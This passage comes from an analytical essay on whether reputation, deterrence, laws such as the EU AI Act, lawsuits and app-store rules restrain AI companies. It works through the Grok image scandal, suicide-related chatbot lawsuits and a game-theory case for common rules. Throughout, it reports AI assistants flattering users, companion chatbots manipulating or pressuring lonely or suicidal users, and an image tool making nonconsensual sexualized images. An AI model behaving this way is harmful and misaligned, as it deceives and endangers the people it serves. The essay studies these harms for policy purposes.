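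Comparing ChatGPT's use on iPhones and Android phones would help separate these explanations. If a scandal drives people away, use should fall within weeks on both. If Google's promotion of Gemini is responsible, the loss should be larger on Android and probably more gradual. A sudden fall on both just after a rival releases a better model would suggest that people left for quality. If price is the reason, use should change most when a company changes its fees or free limits.

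People who leave a product because of a scandal also need a better alternative. If every large assistant flatters its users about equally, someone who quits ChatGPT over flattery may find the same problem elsewhere. Losing that customer still gives OpenAI a reason to change, but a rival that behaves similarly gains one.

### Harms that reputation does not prevent

Bad publicity does a company little harm when users enjoy the conduct it exposes, and it can even make that conduct more profitable. Grok's downloads rose during its image scandal, and a news story about a jealous, flirtatious AI companion may attract people who want one. Some ChatGPT users knew that it flattered them and were grateful for the praise.

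People who are harmed by a company's product but aren't its customers can't take their business elsewhere, so they depend on customers, employees or investors who care enough to act for them. The British share prices suggest that investors, at least, do not expect this kind of harm to cost a company much.

Reputation also gives almost no protection when nobody can trace a harm to its cause, such as loneliness that builds up over years of using a companion app. If the chance of exposure is only one in 1,000 a year, a company with an honest profit of 10 and a d of 0.9 will refuse to cause the harm only if it would gain less than 0.09. An established, profitable company would then cause the harm for 1% more profit.

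Sometimes people can identify the harm but not the company responsible, which weakens each company's reason to behave well, as in Baland and Ferroni's model. A user of a companion app may not know which developer's model writes her character's replies. If the replies manipulate her, the app may lose a customer, but the developer can keep selling the same model to other apps.

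## Law, liability and app-store rules as restraints

Courts and regulators can act for people whom a company's concern for its reputation does not protect, and app stores can cut a product off from many of its customers. Whether these threats change a company's behavior depends on how large, likely and immediate the penalty is.

### When a penalty deters

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analyzed crime as a choice between a gain and a risk of punishment. In a simple version of his argument, a company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

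p × F ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ > G

Here G is what the company gains by breaking the rule, F is the penalty, p is the chance of paying it, t is the number of years until payment and r is the yearly discount rate. Suppose the gain is 100, the penalty is 400 and the chance of paying is 30%. An immediate penalty has an expected cost of 120, which exceeds the gain and deters the company. If the penalty comes three years later and the discount rate is 10%, its expected cost today is about 90, so breaking the rule is profitable.

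Three years' delay has the same effect here as cutting the chance of a penalty from 30% to 22.5%. An authority could make up for it with a penalty of about 444. Delay matters much more if the company may close before it is penalized. A company with a 44% chance of closing each year has only an 18% chance of surviving three years, which reduces the expected cost from 90 to about 16. A larger fine also does little if the company can't pay it. If the company has assets of 150, even an immediate fine of 400 costs it only 45 on average.

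Stopping the conduct quickly can work better than a large fine, because it reduces the gain. If the gain of 100 builds up evenly over three years and a regulator ends the conduct after six months, the company gains only about 17. The late penalty, worth 90 today, is then more than enough to outweigh the gain.

### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The system must also have caused significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

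The last condition, significant harm, excludes much of the conduct that wins users. A teaser that keeps someone chatting for another 80 seconds is manipulative, but hardly a significant harm. An AI companion that talks a suicidal user out of seeking help could well qualify. Flattery is harder to classify, since a company that trained its assistant on users' ratings could argue that it never intended to manipulate anyone. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it doesn't mention loneliness.

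The EU added a ban on nudification tools after the Grok scandal. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly agreed, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rule if it sells a tool for this purpose, or if its general image tool foreseeably produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. Grok's image editor in January would probably have failed the second test.

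| Law | Conduct it covers | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Harmful manipulation; nudification tools | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | Deceptive design on platforms; large platforms that fail to assess and reduce serious risks | The Commission, for the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
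| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms that fail to protect users from illegal content, or children from harmful content | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms that leave up intimate images for more than 48 hours after a valid request | Federal Trade Commission | About $53,000 per violation |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Companion chatbots without suicide protocols or safeguards for minors, or that users could mistake for people | Injured users, by suing | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
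| New York's companion law | Companion chatbots that don't disclose that they are AI or lack a suicide protocol | State attorney general | $15,000 a day |

The American laws cover only companion apps that fit their definitions. According to Rijo, California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, while New York's covers those that remember the user, raise emotional questions unprompted and keep up a personal dialogue. A company could therefore escape New York's law by stopping its chatbot from asking about feelings unprompted. That might be an improvement, but the chatbot could still pressure users who say goodbye.

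Neither state law bans emotional pressure in general. China's internet regulator went further in December 2025, when it published draft rules for AI that imitates human personalities. The rules would ban emotional manipulation, require a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and require a human to take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide. If a company refused to comply, regulators could order it to suspend its service.

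Since August 2026 the AI Act has required chatbots to tell people they are talking to AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rule is easy to enforce, but it probably does little to prevent manipulation, because most people who use a companion app already know that the character isn't human.

### Official action over Grok

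Regulators responded to Grok's sexualized images within days, but they have been much slower to impose penalties. The table counts from December 29, 2025, when the 11-day surge in those images began.

| Date | Event | Days since December 29 |
|---|---|---|
| January 5, 2026 | Ofcom contacts X | 7 |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 14 |
| January 15 | X says it has stopped Grok's account from making intimate images of people | 17 |
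| January 16 | California's attorney general orders xAI to stop | 18 |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens a case under the Digital Services Act | 28 |
| October 14 | Ofcom narrows its investigation | 289 |
| December 3 | The Commission still has not decided its case | 339 |

X changed Grok ten days after Ofcom first contacted it. Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but kept investigating. The timing suggests that official pressure worked long before any fine, though Ofcom was not the only source of pressure. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes data protection inquiries in Ireland and Britain, and reports that governments in several other countries investigated Grok, demanded that X remove images or temporarily blocked the chatbot. A company loses users as soon as its product is blocked, so a block avoids the problem of a penalty that comes much later.

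The change was also incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A company under investigation has a strong reason to announce a fix, so regulators need to test whether it works. Ofcom announced such a test in February, using accounts and devices that its researchers controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert.

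Ofcom ran into a gap in the law that same month. It could investigate X as the platform on which people shared the images, but Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom found xAI, which built the tool, to be outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom (2026) set out the limits of the Online Safety Act for AI chatbots.

In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported that some accounts without verified ages had been able to see pornography on X. X fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it, so Ofcom dropped the issue without making a finding and concentrated on illegal content. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which must come before any fine, but it planned another update by the end of the year. Dropping the issue got children protected sooner, but companies may also conclude that they can avoid a fine by correcting a problem after a regulator finds it.

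The Commission's case concerns whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the Commission should make clear that a platform can't leave a built-in service out of its assessment. She also doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing laws.

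An earlier case against X shows how long enforcement can take. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue check marks misled users about which accounts were genuine. In July 2026, it approved X's plan to comply (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). X is asking a European court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department backed that request in September (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press, 2026). If the Grok case also takes two years, a decision will come in early 2028, and any appeal will come after that.

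The size of a fine could matter more than the delay. If the Commission fined SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, 6% of its 2025 revenue, the fine would be $192 million, or about 3% of that business's operating loss. The maximum could be far higher if the Commission counted SpaceX's whole turnover. The gain is even harder to measure, because it may include publicity as well as customers. Vergnolle cites a March report by Le Monde that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, but this remains unproven.

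### Small and foreign companies

Unlike large companies, many nudification and companion apps have no assets or offices that a court can reach. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Oliver Griffiths (2026), who runs online safety at Ofcom, writes that fines can be particularly challenging to recover from overseas sites with no British assets. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but only while the site is breaking the rules. A site can shut out British users when Ofcom investigates, then let them back in later.

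Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom seek an order to block a site that could easily return or has refused to pay a penalty. He also suggests letting it order urgent changes before an investigation ends. Blocking sites that don't pay would strengthen deterrence by making penalties more likely, and urgent orders would do so by reducing the gain from breaking the rules. Both powers would also do more damage if Ofcom were wrong, so sites would need a quick way to appeal.

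Fines on smaller sites can still accompany better conduct. Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced age checks. This is only one case, so it can't show how often fines accompany such changes.

The AI Act's fines can be too low to deter small companies. For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7% of turnover, but for small and medium-sized ones it is the lower of the two. An app whose entire €1 million turnover comes from digitally undressing people in photographs can be fined at most €70,000. Even if that fine were certain and immediate, it wouldn't wipe out the app's profit unless the app was barely profitable. The lower limit protects honest start-ups from ruin, but to deter an app like this one, an authority has to shut it down.

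The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that shortly before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. Belgium had a draft law but no date for a vote. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticizes the ban as rushed and points out that European companies can still export systems that the AI Act prohibits at home.

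### Lawsuits over chatbots

Victims can sue without waiting for a regulator. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.ai, and Google after her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to one of the app's characters and died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several similar ones without disclosing the terms.

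The settlement came almost two years after the boy's death. By then Character.ai had stopped offering open-ended chat to minors, so the lawsuits may have changed its behavior before it paid any damages, though it was also under pressure from regulators and the press. A secret settlement does less to deter other companies, because they can't tell how much a similar case would cost them.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI rushed the model's release to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI denies responsibility and says Raine broke its terms of use. Seven more suits followed that November, and eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, partly over the design of ChatGPT's agreeable manner.

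Causation is the hardest part of these cases. A chat log can show what an assistant told someone, but not what the person would have done without the assistant. The problem is worse for slower harms. If an app makes 100,000 people slightly lonelier, each has a weak claim, too small to pay for a lawyer. California's minimum of $1,000 per violation makes small claims more worthwhile, but users still have to notice that the app has injured them.

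States can also apply older laws to new products. Rijo reports that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. The state already decides who may claim to be a psychiatrist, so it does not need to prove that the chatbot manipulated anyone.

### The social media verdicts

Two American juries found against social media companies in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood argued that their addictive design had damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Both companies said they would appeal.

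The Los Angeles award is tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Meta's share, $4.2 million, equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. But courts use early trials like this one to help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. About 1,600 plaintiffs had brought related claims in California. If each won $6 million, the total would be $9.6 billion, though many may lose or settle for much less.

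The Los Angeles case matters for AI companies because it concerned design. Section 230, an American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers focused on features that the companies had built themselves, such as endless scrolling. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, which should make that protection harder to claim. An appeals court could still reject the argument about design, and this uncertainty lowers p in the deterrence condition for some executives and raises it for others.

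In a lawsuit, a judge can also order a company to hand over its internal messages and test results, including those from an A/B test in which a more manipulative version won. This makes it riskier to run such tests and ignore the results. It also gives a company a reason not to look for harm, unless the law penalizes ignorance too.

### Apple and Google as gatekeepers

Apple and Google can punish an app much faster than a court can. Apple's store rules forbid overtly sexual material, and Google's specifically forbid apps that claim to undress people. Removal takes effect at once and can deprive an app of most of its new customers, wherever its owner lives.

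The stores have not enforced these rules consistently. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, identified 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photographs. It put their total downloads at 705 million and their revenue at $117 million. Some were general image editors or face-swapping apps, so most of the downloads may have been for other uses. Apple said it removed 28 of the apps, and Google suspended several, though both companies could have found the apps before an outside group did.

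Apple and Google also had some financial reason not to look, since they usually take between 15% and 30% of what users spend in an app. Their share of that revenue would be roughly $18 million to $35 million. This is trivial for either company, so carelessness is probably a better explanation than greed. But a store that earns nothing extra from checking apps may check too few of them.

Pressure on the stores continued through the year. In November, three senators questioned companies about "nudify" apps in their stores and advertisements (U.S. Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps*, 2026). In December, the European Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). It asked how they assess the risk of fueling gender-based violence and how they keep users, including minors,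 from downloading illegal apps (Sky TG24, *Deepfake sessuali e AI*, 2026).

Apple and Google treated Grok more gently than the small apps. The same senators had asked both companies in January to remove Grok and X, but Grok stayed available while its downloads rose. NBC News reported in April that Apple had told the senators it had privately threatened to remove Grok unless xAI improved its moderation. If so, the threat may have contributed to xAI's restrictions, but it was not public at the time, so other developers could not learn from it.

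App-store rules may restrain newcomers more than established companies, whereas reputation seems to do the opposite. A store has more to lose by removing a famous app, since users may complain and the owner may sue. The owner of a well-known app can also negotiate, while developers of small apps can expect removal without much warning.

Age ratings are another weak point. Rijo cites a count by the firm Deepsee.io in which 60% of companion apps had ratings that made them accessible to minors. Of the 306 apps in both stores, 106 were open to minors on Google's store but rated 17+ on Apple's. Developers supply the information behind these ratings, so a developer who wants younger users has a reason to describe an app as mild. A store could catch many of these cases by comparing the two ratings.

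### Side effects of regulation

Rules can drive out products that nobody meant to ban. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

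The researchers also used an economic model to estimate that the privacy law reduced the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long term. This estimate leaves out any benefit from greater privacy. It also depends on how well the model predicts the success of apps that never existed, whereas the departures of existing apps were observed in the data.

For AI products, whether such departures are good or bad depends on which products leave. Suppose a law required age checks and safety tests that cost $500,000 a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, but far more than most companion apps earn. Nearly all of those apps would close or ignore the law. Some of them manipulate people, but others may be as considerate as Flourish, and the apps that obey the law are the most likely to leave.

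Privacy laws can also increase large companies' market share at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that a week after the EU's privacy law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, so compliance costs don't always give large companies a lasting advantage.

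A safety law that closes many small apps might worsen conduct it doesn't mention, because the remaining apps would face less competition. Wang found that Chinese apps asked for slightly more access to personal data after a government crackdown removed their foreign rivals.

Users can also move to products that ignore the rules. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) studied American states that required pornography sites to check ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The study measured searches rather than visits, and the laws may still have kept some children away. But interest shifted from the site that complied to one that didn't, so the market as a whole improved much less than the compliant site did.

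AI users have an even easier way around the rules, because they can run an uncensored model on their own computers. The EU's nudification ban might not apply to a developer whose model needs major changes before it can make such images. It could apply to a hobbyist who publishes a modified copy, if an authority can identify them. Most people won't go to this trouble, so a rule can still greatly reduce the harm without ending it.

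### A common rule and voluntary restraint

A company that limits its own product may lose users to a rival that doesn't, but a rule can limit both products. In this invented example, each of two companies decides whether to limit its product or push ethical limits. Each pair of numbers gives company A's profit, then company B's.

| | B restrains | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
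| A pushes | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

A earns more by pushing ethical limits, whatever B does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if B restrains its product, and 8 instead of 6 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both push and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both held back. If only A's owner restrains her product, she gives up 2 in profit and B's users are no better off.

If a law adds an expected penalty of 4 for pushing ethical limits, A would earn 9 by pushing alone, less than the 10 it earns when both companies obey. If B pushes, A still does better by obeying, because it earns 6 instead of 4. Both companies therefore obey, pay no penalty and each earn 2 more than they did without the law. Companies in this position have a reason to support the law even if they care only about profit.

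Companies A and B would oppose the rule if a third product were outside the law's reach. Suppose that a foreign app attracts the users who want what A and B no longer offer, and reduces each company's earnings by 3. Each then earns 7 under the rule, compared with 8 without it. Weak enforcement abroad can therefore lead companies that obey a rule to stop supporting it.

This example best fits conduct that users enjoy or that harms a stranger. It doesn't fit tactics that users dislike enough to leave over, as they say they would with role-played restraint. A company gains nothing by being the only one to use such a tactic, so voluntary limits can last.

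A rule also needs to describe conduct that an authority can recognize. Investigators can check whether a tool undresses people in photographs, but they would struggle to decide how much praise for a business plan is too much. For flattery, requiring every large company to run the same published test and report the results may be more practical. Customers could then see which companies had given up flattery, and no company would have to do so alone.
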